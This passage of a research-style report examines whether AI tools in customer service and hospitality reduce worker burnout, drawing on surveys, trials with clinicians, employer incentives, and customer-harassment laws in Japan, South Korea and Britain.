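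This search excluded working papers, conference papers and anything not in English, so it could have missed a front-office trial. It also doesn't include a Balkan survey of 1,234 hospitality workers that used the standard burnout questionnaire. But the large front-office trials outside the search measured outcomes other than burnout. Ni and colleagues measured how fast Alibaba's workers were, how customers rated them and how often customers came back. The debt-collection experiments in *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* mainly measured money. Zhang and Narayandas came closest to measuring burnout, by asking the meal-delivery company's workers about their mood at the end of each day.

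The Alibaba trial was easily large enough to detect a small difference in burnout. Even if only half of its 5,940 workers had answered a burnout questionnaire, it would have had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. But four weeks is a short time for burnout to change, and Alibaba gave the tool to everybody the day after the trial ended, which left no group without it for a later comparison.

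### Emotional exhaustion

The most favourable evidence on exhaustion is the Balkan survey. Lukić Nikolić, Ostojić and Labus (2025), in *The impact of service robots on employee burnout in the hospitality industry*, surveyed employees in Croatia, Serbia, Montenegro, and Bosnia and Herzegovina between January and October 2024. Of the 1,234 who answered, 758 worked with service robots, a category that includes machines that check in guests, deliver items or prepare food. All of them completed the *Maslach Burnout Inventory*. Their average scores, out of 6, were:

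| Part of burnout | With robots | Without robots |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional exhaustion | 2.55 | 3.35 |
| Depersonalisation | 2.28 | 2.62 |
| Sense of accomplishment | 3.06 | 4.35 |

The size of the exhaustion gap is easier to grasp by pairing every worker who had a robot with every worker who didn't. The study's test statistic, divided by the number of pairs, gives the share in which the robot user was the more exhausted:

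126,223.5 / (758 × 476) ≈ 0.35

If each worker with the robot is paired with one without it, the worker with the robot was less exhausted in about 65% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. That is a respectable gap, but Lukić Nikolić and colleagues did not adjust for job, employer or country when they compared the two groups. Some of the workers may also have rarely met customers.

Contact with robots may affect exhaustion through the kind of acting that workers do. *Rethinking Emotional Labour in Hospitality* (2026) used data from 410 hotel employees. Those who interacted more with robots did more deep acting and less surface acting, which has the stronger link with poor well-being. However, when employees dealt with robots and customers at the same time, surface acting increased and the link between customer contact and deep acting weakened.

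This reversal matters for front-office work because guests are watching. A receptionist whose check-in robot freezes in front of a tired guest has to fix it while looking untroubled, which a porter loading a delivery robot in a back corridor does not have to do. The study measured surface acting rather than burnout, so it does not show whether the extra acting exhausts anyone.

Better-designed research on AI use in general has found no link with exhaustion. For *Social comparison contributes to work exhaustion*, Savolainen, Osma and colleagues (2026) surveyed employed adults in Finland three times at six-month intervals, starting with 2,109 people in autumn 2024. Frequent AI use at work was not associated with exhaustion on the Maslach scale, but a tendency to compare oneself with others was. Because the sample covered all kinds of jobs, the overall result could hide a benefit or harm to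 call-centre workers.

### Fear of replacement

Several surveys link AI to higher burnout, because they measure what workers fear from AI instead of how they use it. Researchers call this fear "AI awareness", a rather misleading name for the belief that AI could take one's job.

Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Association Between AI Awareness and Emotional Exhaustion*, surveyed 303 employees of private companies in China, not all of them in service jobs. On five-point scales, the employees rated statements such as "I think AI could replace my job" and answered Maslach's questions on exhaustion. AI awareness, meaning fear of being replaced by AI, strongly predicted exhaustion, with a coefficient of 0.648. The coefficient fell to 0.159 after adjusting for job insecurity and work interfering with family life, so these two factors accounted for about three quarters of the link. The survey of 432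 hotel employees in China in Fang and colleagues' review also found more burnout among people with more AI awareness.

Exhaustion could also cause the fear, since a worn-out clerk may be more pessimistic about his prospects. A diary study by Yi and Kumar (2026), *AI awareness and the breakdown of daily recovery*, makes the order of events somewhat clearer. It followed 119 frontline employees of five luxury hotels on China's east coast for ten workdays and collected 965 daily reports. The employees rated their fear of AI near the end of each shift and answered questions about their evening before going to bed. Greater fear went with more difficulty switching off from work, which in turn went with more conflict between work and family. The link was weaker among resilient employees.

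Yi and Kumar did not measure burnout, and they chose hotels that had invested heavily in AI, where workers may feel more threatened by it than elsewhere. But poor recovery in the evening could plausibly lead to exhaustion. The diary research on customer mistreatment found that the effects of a bad evening carried over into the next day, and a clerk may start his shift just as tired whether he lay awake thinking about the chatbot or about a passenger.

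An answer-suggestion tool could therefore both relieve and exhaust the same person. It calms the passenger who is shouting about her insulin, but it also shows the clerk that software can write his kindest sentences. If the two effects are about equal, a survey will find no link between AI and burnout, even though the tool strongly affects workers. A three-wave survey of 416 South Korean professionals, which Fang and colleagues include, fits this idea. It found no significant direct link between AI adoption and burnout, but it did find an indirect link through job stress, which was weaker among people who felt confident using AI.

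Their review includes harms other than fear of losing the job. In another one-off survey, of 953 Chinese delivery riders, several features of management by algorithm were associated with higher burnout on a Maslach scale. Riders meet customers only briefly, but this is some of the closest evidence on burnout for front-office workers whose software also scores them.

### Depersonalisation and pride in the work

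In the Balkan survey, workers with robots also scored lower on depersonalisation, though the gap was smaller. If you paired a worker who had a robot with one who didn't, the worker with the robot was less detached in about 60% of pairs. Lukić Nikolić and colleagues suggest that robots spare people some of the constant contact that makes them detach.

The same workers felt they accomplished much less. The midpoint of their scores was 1.13, compared with 5.00 among workers without robots, on a scale where 1 means once a year or less and 5 means several times a week. This difference is probably too large for robots alone to explain. Perhaps the robots were concentrated in jobs that already offered little to be proud of. If robots did cause part of the difference, they may have improved two parts of burnout while worsening the third.

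Work-design research, which studies how the content and organisation of a job affect the person doing it, can help explain these mixed results. In *Artificial intelligence and work design*, Jooss, Solnet and colleagues (2025) examined AI in frontline service by considering whether work is stimulating, builds mastery, allows autonomy, involves good relationships and is tolerable. They drew on earlier evidence from education, finance, healthcare, hospitality and retail, and concluded that the effects depend on both the sector and the technology. For example, a robot that carries luggage might make a hotel porter's job more tolerable, while one that recommends restaurants might take away the part of the job he was good at. The paper is conceptual and provides no new data on burnout.

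Robots that fail may increase depersonalisation. *Paying for robotic errors* (2025) draws on interviews with 25 hospitality workers in China and a two-stage survey of 435. It identifies three sources of stress when robots go wrong: mistreatment by customers, unreliable machines, and tasks that workers feel they shouldn't have to do. Workers who responded with surface acting tended to become more depersonalised and put less effort into recovering the service, while those who used deep acting tended to feel more empathy and put in more effort.

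### Intention to quit

Evidence on quitting is just as divided. Lukić Nikolić and colleagues cite an earlier survey by Lukić Nikolić and Labus in the same four countries, which found that working with robots was associated with less exhaustion and a weaker intention to quit. *Hospitality labor leakage and dynamic turnover behaviors*, based on 259 frontline hotel employees, found that AI awareness increased job insecurity, which in turn strengthened the intention to quit. The effect was strongest for the intention to move to a company outside the hotel industry.

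Leaving the industry rather than changing hotels makes sense if workers expect every hotel to buy the same machines. A receptionist who fears the check-in robot gains little by moving to another hotel. Her leaving the industry is worse for it than her joining a competitor, because the industry also loses her experience with difficult guests.

Both results concern intentions to leave, and many people who say they want to leave never do. The best figures on actual departures are still those of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that new workers with an answer-suggestion tool left at a lower rate.

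### Why calm workers and AI may go together

The main trouble with one-off surveys is that workers with AI may have differed from the others before it arrived. In the Balkan survey, for example:

observed gap = effect of the robots + gap that would exist without them

Workers with robots scored 0.80 points lower on exhaustion, on average, than workers without them. If the hotels that could afford robots also paid better and had enough staff, their workers might have scored 0.5 points lower anyway, and the robots would account for only 0.3 points of the gap. If hotels had instead given robots to their most overworked departments, whose staff would otherwise have scored 0.3 points higher, the robots would have lowered exhaustion by 1.1 points. The survey data are consistent with both cases.

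Temperament could also explain a link between AI use and lower burnout, because calm workers may take to new technology more readily. Cheng and Jiang (2026), in *Customer Mistreatment and Venting to Conversational AI*, surveyed 394 frontline hospitality workers in China who had all used chatbots or similar AI. Those who used AI more often were slightly less exhausted (a correlation of −0.16), but this doesn't establish that AI protected them.

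But workers who vented to AI about their jobs were much more exhausted (0.57). Cheng and Jiang's explanation is that mistreatment by customers exhausts workers, who then look for somewhere to complain. This is more sensible than concluding that complaining to a chatbot wears people out, and it fits their finding that mistreatment reported in the first survey predicted exhaustion two weeks later. However, they measured exhaustion and venting in the same survey, so the data can't show which came first or whether the venting helped.

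These two correlations come from the same people but have opposite signs. A researcher who asked workers only whether they used AI would group calm people who enjoy new software with unhappy people who use a chatbot after midnight.

Studies can also mislead by leaving out workers who have already quit. Suppose a hotel has 100 receptionists, of whom 30 score 5 on exhaustion and 70 score 2, for an average of 2.9. The hotel buys robots, which change nobody's score, but 15 of the exhausted receptionists resign before researchers arrive. The average among the remaining 85 is 2.5, so exhaustion seems to have fallen although nobody feels any better. The result would be the same if the robots had driven those 15 people out.

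Savolainen and colleagues followed the same workers over time, which removes much of the distortion from differences in temperament. This method accounts for workers who leave their jobs only if researchers keep surveying them afterward.

### Polite customers, fast chats and low turnover

Few studies measure burnout. Customer politeness is probably the best substitute among the things employers already record, because rudeness contributes to exhaustion. But burnout has other causes, and AI can make some of them worse while it makes customers more polite. If passengers stop swearing at a clerk but he expects to lose his job by spring, the chat logs will record only the drop in swearing.

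Speed is a much weaker guide to burnout. In the trial by Ni and colleagues, access to the tool shortened chats by 1.1%, or about five seconds of an average chat of nearly eight minutes. A larger reduction would give workers a rest only if their employer didn't fill the time with another customer. A fast chat can even be a symptom of burnout, since workers who no longer care about customers have little reason to ask follow-up questions. The Taobao workers who made less effort after emotional handovers show that a short contribution isn't always a sign of efficiency.

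Low turnover is weak evidence of low burnout, even though quitting is a serious decision, because people stay in exhausting jobs when they can't find another. If every call centre in a city replaces half of its staff with bots, an exhausted clerk has fewer jobs to move to, and resignations may fall while burnout rises. Turnover can also rise when burnout falls, because a clerk who gets home with some energy left might use it to apply for a better job.

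### What trials with doctors and nurses found

Healthcare researchers have run the kind of trial that customer service lacks, mostly on AI note-taking software that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical record. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviews 21 studies of clinicians using AI, including two randomised trials of this software.

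In a 12-week trial by Lukac and colleagues with 238 physicians, exhaustion fell by 0.27 points on a scale from 0 to 4. In a 24-week trial by Afshar and colleagues with 66 practitioners, a combined measure of exhaustion and interpersonal disengagement, which is close to depersonalisation, fell by 0.44 points. Garcia and colleagues tested something closer to an answer-suggestion tool, giving 162 physicians GPT-4 drafts of replies to patients' messages. Exhaustion fell by 0.33 points in five weeks, but the study had no control group, and 30% of participants did not answer the follow-up survey.

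Gong and colleagues pooled these three results and estimated an average fall of 0.35 points. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably lie, ran from −1.03 to 0.33, so burnout at another clinic could fall a lot or rise slightly. The researchers rated the evidence on burnout as low-certainty, partly because it came from volunteers who adopted the technology early.

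Studies without a control group should be read with particular caution. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports that among 263 clinicians in six health systems, the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. Clinicians may volunteer for such a pilot when their paperwork is at its worst. If so, some would have felt better a month later without the software. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports no significant change in burnout symptoms in another pilot. Heavier users of the software saved only 13.6 minutes of note-writing a day according to records, although most participants believed they were saving hours each week.

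These trials do show that AI can reduce exhaustion when it removes a task that people find draining. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* explains that for American clinicians, that task is largely paperwork and messages. The baggage clerk's draining task is dealing with an angry passenger. Software that fills in his lost-luggage form may spare him some typing, but he will still have to deal with her shouting.

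Clinicians also have more control over the time they save. A doctor who finishes her notes early can go home or give the next patient more attention, while a clerk who finishes early usually gets the next caller. Doctors' jobs aren't at risk from note-taking software either, so it is less likely to cause the fear of being replaced that accompanied exhaustion in the Chinese surveys.

A trial with nurses is more relevant to the emotional side of front-office work. Baek and Cha, whose study Gong and colleagues also review, randomly assigned 120 South Korean nurses to three groups to test an AI-based app designed to reduce burnout. Over four weeks, the app users' scores fell from 62.6 to 42.0 on a 100-point measure of burnout from dealing with the people they cared for. This is the best reason to think that a tool such as Care-Pilot could reduce burnout as well as write pleasant messages. But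 nurses can often see that a patient is rude because he is in pain, which makes reappraisal easier than with a customer who wants a free upgrade. The trial was also too short to show whether the benefit lasts.

Even the savings on paperwork may not carry over to call centres. Lee (2026), in *S. Korea*, reports on a survey of South Korean call-centre workers. In the article's headline, workers describe spending "an extra hour after shifts" processing calls since AI arrived. Of those surveyed, 63.1% had dealt with customers' complaints about the AI itself.

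## Who gains when employers, customers and workers have unequal power?

Suppose an AI tool makes a baggage clerk's job easier. He traces suitcases faster, passengers shout at him less, and he goes home with some energy left. He could now serve more passengers, and the airline decides whether he will.

Das Swain and colleagues, citing Fisk and Neville (2011), call the relationship between employers, customers and front-office workers asymmetric. An airline can replace a clerk, and a passenger can fly with another airline next time, but the clerk can't easily change jobs or customers. Front-office work often pays badly, employers tend to regard it as low-skilled, and workers have little say in how to respond when a customer mistreats them.

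Many firms deliberately widen the power gap between customers and workers. According to the business school emlyon, the maxim that the customer is king shifts power from workers to customers, and online reviews have shifted it further. Freelancers on some platforms depend on reviews to get work. Hadjisolomou et al. (2024) argue that in hospitality this culture implies that paying customers can abuse staff without evident penalty, while staff are expected to put up with it.

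Sociologists call the idea that the customer is in charge "customer sovereignty". It is partly a myth. An airline that promises to put passengers first, for example, still has rules about what it will pay for a late suitcase, and the passenger learns the rules from a clerk who didn't write them and can't change them.

*Customer abuse to service workers* (Korczynski and Evans, 2013) coded 30 book-length ethnographies of service jobs to find the conditions under which abuse becomes frequent. Frequent abuse was associated with a combination of four conditions: the promotion of customer sovereignty, workers with weak bargaining power, customers of higher social status than the workers, and service organised as brief encounters. This comparison can't establish cause, but it suggests that much abuse comes from how firms and economies organise service, as well as from bad-tempered people. An AI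 tool that calms the worker doesn't change any of these four conditions.

### Who does this work

Korczynski (2022) cites a 2009 estimate that 28% of the British labour force worked below senior professional level in jobs that mainly involved dealing with customers. Das Swain and colleagues call front-office work "pink-collar", meaning that employers have traditionally filled these jobs with women. The Korea Times reports that women do most of the extra work that AI leaves to staff in Korea, and that it is unclear whether employers recognise or pay for it.

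Many of these workers also live far from the customers they serve, as most did at the software company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied. Those in the Philippines who serve American businesses often work overnight. They may depend on a contractor for their wages, while a company on another continent sets the service standards and buys the AI.

### The argument that employers take relief back

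Critics of AI tools can use this imbalance to argue that any relief will be temporary:

1. AI saves workers time or leaves them calmer.
2. The employer decides how many people to employ and how much each of them must do.
3. An employer who notices spare capacity will use it.

The employer would then respond to the benefit by giving each worker more customers, employing fewer workers or, because the staff are coping, no longer bothering to prevent abuse.

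How much of the gain employers can take back from workers depends on the tool. The software company's tool raised output by 15%, but Alibaba's saved only about five seconds a chat, which is too little to reorganise a call centre around.

The employer's control over staffing and targets is harder to dispute. Pannini and Benassi found that British call centres often consulted workers' representatives only after deciding to adopt AI. By then the representatives had little chance to influence its effects on targets, pay or discipline.

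Who gains depends mainly on whether employers use the spare capacity the AI tool creates. Managers warned Brynjolfsson and colleagues that any bigger bonuses from the tool might not last, because contact centres commonly raise targets when too many people meet them. Economists call this a ratchet effect. Suppose an airline pays a bonus to clerks who solve 100 problems a week. With the tool, a clerk solves 115 and earns the bonus. If the airline then raises the target to 115, he has to deal with 15 more customers a week than before the tool for the same pay.

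The employer could also cut jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the software company could handle the same number of problems with 12% fewer hours of work, which is roughly what a 15% rise in productivity implies. They had no data on pay or staffing, so they couldn't see whether the company cut jobs.

Some employers have announced such cuts. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said in 2025 that AI agents had allowed it to reduce its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000, though it moved some of them to other jobs. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced the same year that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot. The Finance Sector Union objected that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime to deal with them. The bank then reversed the decision and admitted that the jobs were not redundant.

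These cases show that some employers cut jobs when they adopt AI, sometimes before the AI has saved enough work to justify the cuts. The cases don't show how common this is. Companies also have reasons to exaggerate what their AI can do, particularly when they sell it, as Salesforce does.

Other evidence counts against the argument. Alibaba did not give workers more customers to serve at once when it let AI handle routine chats, at least during the experiment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also point out that some people now avoid contacting a company because they expect a long wait and poor help. If better service leads them to ask for help again, the company may still need as many workers. This would protect jobs, but each worker would be as busy as before.

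### How much can an employer take back?

Even an employer who fills every spare minute may not cancel the whole benefit. Suppose a tool reduces the hostile share of a worker's contacts by a fraction f, and the employer increases the number of contacts per worker by a fraction g. The number of hostile contacts per worker changes by this factor:

(1 − f)(1 + g)

A clerk who takes 15% more contacts still meets fewer hostile customers than before if the AI tool cuts the share of contacts that are hostile by more than 13%.

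At the software company, the share of chats in which a customer asked for a manager fell by almost 25%. Each worker took 15% more chats but still received fewer of these requests. The employer would have had to give each worker about a third more chats to cancel the improvement. Asking for a manager is a mild form of hostility, and this comparison leaves out the effort of serving the extra polite customers. But it suggests that employers take back some of the relief, though not always all of it.

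Workers fare worse with tools that help them cope without calming the customer. Care-Pilot, which offers the clerk a calming message, does little to change how many passengers insult him, so f is close to zero. If the airline responds to his better mood by giving him 15% more contacts, he gets about 15% more insults, though he may cope better with each one.

### Does costly turnover protect workers?

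Defenders of AI tools reply that employers also lose when workers burn out. When a clerk quits, the employer loses their knowledge and must train a replacement. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite estimates that each departure costs an American contact centre between $10,000 and $20,000. Calmer workers may also make fewer mistakes, since hostile encounters impair memory. On this view, employers who understand their own interests will let workers keep much of the relief.

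The strength of this reply depends on how turnover costs compare with wages. Suppose the airline pays 20 clerks $40,000 a year each. Twelve leave every year, and replacing each costs $15,000. A tool that reduces departures to nine saves the airline $45,000. If the airline instead uses the tool to cut working hours by 12%, it saves the wages of 2.4 clerks, or $96,000.

Suppose the cuts make the remaining clerks so busy that twelve leave each year again. The airline loses the $45,000 but keeps the $96,000, so it is still $51,000 better off than if it had left staffing alone. Leaving staffing alone would be the better choice only if replacing a clerk cost more than $32,000. Replacing a technician who needs months of training might cost that much, but replacing somebody who learns the job in a few weeks probably wouldn't.

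AI may also make workers cheaper to replace. At the software company, workers with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't. This helps nervous new recruits, but it also means the company loses less when an exhausted worker leaves, so it has less reason to prevent it.

Experienced workers have a further complaint, because the tool learned partly from the best performers' chats and now suggests their ways of calming a furious customer to everyone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask whether companies should pay workers for the data they provide. One manager told them that some contact centres already ask highly skilled workers to review the AI's suggestions and write better ones. Workers who do this well are more useful for now, but their improvements may make their colleagues easier to replace later.

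Turnover gives employers a limited reason to share the benefit of AI assistance with workers. It protects workers only if they can credibly threaten to leave, which is hard when other call centres are cutting jobs too.

### The right to end the call

An employer can reduce abuse without AI by letting workers hang up, warning customers in writing, recording calls or banning people who keep abusing staff.

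In *Client Abuse to Public Welfare Workers*, Stroebaek and Korczynski describe a Danish office that gave its staff a way to escape abuse from clients. In 2008 they interviewed 25 caseworkers, 23 of them women, who dealt with divorce, child support and similar matters. Clients were waiting 20 to 25 weeks for their cases to be settled, instead of the usual 8 to 12, and many rang up furious. Colleagues told one recruit that she would soon become immune to being called a "stupid bitch", and six months later she had heard it many times.

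Caseworkers could pass any abusive call to their manager. They could also tell the client to change their tone, hang up if that failed, and email the manager to warn him of a possible complaint. They rarely used either option, but they valued having them and felt that their managers trusted them to judge when a client had gone too far.

Passing the call to a manager shifts the burden to someone who has more authority than the caseworker and doesn't risk a reprimand for ending the conversation. Hanging up relieves the caseworker without shifting the burden to anyone else, unless the client calls back. Knowing that they can hang up may also make the first insult easier for caseworkers to bear, because they don't have to wonder how many more will follow.

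The caseworkers' job security mattered as much as the telephone rules. One client believed she had got a caseworker fired and threatened to do the same to the replacement, who told her that the previous caseworker had left for another job. Workers can give that answer only if their employer doesn't fire people because a customer demands it.

The Danish office was unusual in ways that favoured its staff. Some were lawyers, all were public employees, and clients couldn't take their divorce cases elsewhere. The right to hang up didn't make abuse rare there, and because Stroebaek and Korczynski interviewed workers instead of measuring exhaustion, their study doesn't show how much relief that right provides.

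The long wait caused much of the anger, so hiring more caseworkers would have prevented some of it. The best use of AI could do the same by settling simple cases faster, but an employer could then cut staff until the queue is as long as before. A rule on minimum staffing would prevent that.

A right to hang up can also be of little use if workers lose pay for using it. If an airline bases bonuses on solved problems and counts every ended call as unsolved, a clerk who hangs up on an abusive passenger loses part of his bonus. The airline could easily prevent this by leaving such calls out of his results, but it could also easily forget to.

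### What the law requires

Japan, South Korea and Britain now all require employers to protect workers from customers, but they cover different behaviour.

| | In force | Behaviour covered | Main duty of the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Since 1 October 2026 | Demands or conduct beyond socially acceptable limits that harm the working environment | Adopt a policy, help victims and prepare for the worst offenders |
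| South Korea | Since 2018, widened in 2021 | Verbal abuse, violence and similar conduct that harms a worker's health or clearly threatens to | Pause the work or move the worker to other work |
| Britain | Since 30 October 2026 | Harassment connected with a protected characteristic, such as sex or race | Take all reasonable steps to prevent it |

Japan's definition is the broadest. In its February 2026 guideline, the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare explains that either the content of a demand or the manner of making it can amount to harassment. Its examples of manner include threats, insults, forcing a worker to kneel in apology and keeping somebody on the phone for a long time. Its examples of content include demanding services far beyond the contract and claiming compensation unrelated to the product. An entitled passenger who politely insists on a new wardrobe could therefore be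 harassing the clerk.

The ministry also lists repeatedly sending the same email. Customers' AI assistants can repeat a demand indefinitely without being rude. The guideline does not mention these assistants, but a customer who has one call every hour is arguably responsible for the calls.

According to the ministry's leaflet on the new rules, employers must take ten measures, including telling workers how the company will deal with harassment, naming someone they can turn to, establishing the facts quickly and promising not to punish people who report harassment. The leaflet's suggested responses to customers are only examples. An employer might record conversations, avoid leaving a worker to face the customer alone, or hang up after a set time if the customer keeps repeating a demand even though the worker has properly explained that it can't be met. For the worst cases, the ministry suggests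 written warnings, refusing service, banning the customer from the premises or seeking a court injunction.

The employer chooses among these responses, so the guideline doesn't itself give the clerk a right to hang up. It does protect customers with real grievances. Employers must distinguish harassment from legitimate complaints, consider whether their own poor service provoked the customer, and respect the rights of disabled people. They must also take care when losing a service could seriously endanger someone's life or health, so an airline could warn the passenger about her threats but should still find her insulin.

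The law also gives customers responsibilities, according to the ministry's slides from March 2026. Tokyo had already banned customer harassment in an ordinance that took effect in April 2025, but the ordinance has no penalties for customers who break it. Japan's national duty is only two months old, so it is too soon to judge its effect on burnout.

Since October 2021, workers in South Korea whose health is at risk from abuse have been able to ask their employer to pause the work or switch them to something else, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. The employer may not dismiss or otherwise punish them for asking. This is closer to a right to end the call than anything in the Japanese guideline.

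Yet KIHASA's *Mental Health Promotion Policies on Customer Service Workers in Korea* concludes that such laws have had "little tangible effect in the workplace" and that call-centre workers remain particularly vulnerable. KIHASA is a state-funded research institute, so this criticism comes from outside the unions.

A worker at Hyundai Motor's call centre developed depression after customers abused her, and a committee recognised it as a workplace injury. The committee confirmed that she had to apologise repeatedly during an episode in June 2022. But the outsourcing company that employed her took no steps to prevent further harm, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Call centre worker's depression recognised as workplace injury after suffering verbal abuse* (2024). By then, the law had required employers to act for years.

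The Korean Confederation of Trade Unions argues that discipline, dismissal and claims for damages make workers afraid to use their right to stop dangerous work. In July 2025 it backed a bill to penalise employers who retaliate, and named emotional labour among its reasons. Fisk and Neville describe the underlying asymmetry, in which a worker who can't afford to lose her job may not use a right that annoys her employer, even when the law forbids retaliation.

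### Britain's second attempt

Britain has tried a similar law before. Under the original *Equality Act 2010*, an employer was liable only if it knew that customers or other outsiders had harassed the worker at least twice before and it had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Parliament repealed the rule in 2013. It had led to only two employment tribunal rulings, according to a UK government impact assessment. Some employers may have improved without a ruling, but workers had little reason to rely on a law that protected them only from the third incident onwards.

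The new rule, in the *Employment Rights Act 2025*, came into force on 30 October 2026 and drops that condition. An employer is liable if a customer harasses an employee in the course of the job and the employer failed to take "all reasonable steps" to prevent it. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action to tackle harassment at work* (2026) gives the examples of a passenger harassing a bus driver and diners intimidating a waiter, and says more specific guidance will follow.

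As the law firm BCLP's *Workplace Harassment* (2026) explains, liability under the rule depends on whether the harassment relates to a characteristic that equality law protects. The rule might well apply if a passenger mocks the clerk's foreign accent, but it probably doesn't if she asks whether he is stupid or lazy. If she also threatens to come and find him, that could be a matter for the police. Much of the customer incivility that exhausts workers is not against any law.

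Acas, the public body that advises British employers and workers, suggests in *Third party harassment* that reasonable steps against harassment might include recording incidents, training staff and telling customers what will happen if they harass somebody. Where the risk is higher, employers are more likely to need enough staff on duty. In its example of a bad employer, a shop owner tells threatened workers that abuse is part of the job and that "plenty of other people" would replace them.

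AI could make this law easier to enforce. Software that records and flags abuse creates evidence that workers have often lacked, and an airline whose system has logged hundreds of racist insults can't plausibly claim it didn't know of the risk. But the airline controls those records, so a clerk who wants to use them needs the right to see them.

### What unions can bargain for

A single worker has little power over how an employer uses AI, but a union can challenge the employer's plan. At the Commonwealth Bank, the union's objection forced a comparison between what the bot was supposed to do and how many calls were actually coming in. Without that objection, 45 people might have lost their jobs, leaving their colleagues to absorb the calls.

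A union has much less influence if it learns about an AI system only after the employer has bought it, as Pannini and Benassi found often happened in Britain. It can then dispute unfair scores but not whether scores should affect pay. British unions gained stronger rights to enter workplaces and win recognition on the same day as the new harassment rule. Japan's ministry advises employers to involve workers or unions when they review their measures against harassment, but doesn't require them to reach an agreement.

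An agreement to protect workers' relief would have to address the ways employers can take it back. It could freeze targets for a year after a new tool arrives, or give workers part of the time saved as breaks between difficult calls. It could also limit the number of hostile contacts per worker, so that when a bot handles mostly the easy contacts, an employer couldn't cut staff in line with the drop in total contacts. It could guarantee that nobody loses pay for ending an abusive call.

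Employers could reasonably object that a fixed limit on hostile contacts is hard to apply when an airport closes and many passengers are angry at once, and that a long freeze on targets could discourage a company from buying a tool that helps its workers. Averaging the limit over a month and setting an end date for the freeze would largely meet both concerns.

Outsourcing is a harder obstacle to overcome. If the airline's chat workers are in Manila and work for a contractor, an agreement with its British staff may not cover them, and the contractor may have promised the airline a price per chat that is too low to allow for breaks. Acas advises employers to review supplier contracts to make sure they include the relevant parts of the employer's harassment policy. An airline could go further and write into the contract the right to end abusive chats and a price that doesn't fall each time the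 AI gets faster.
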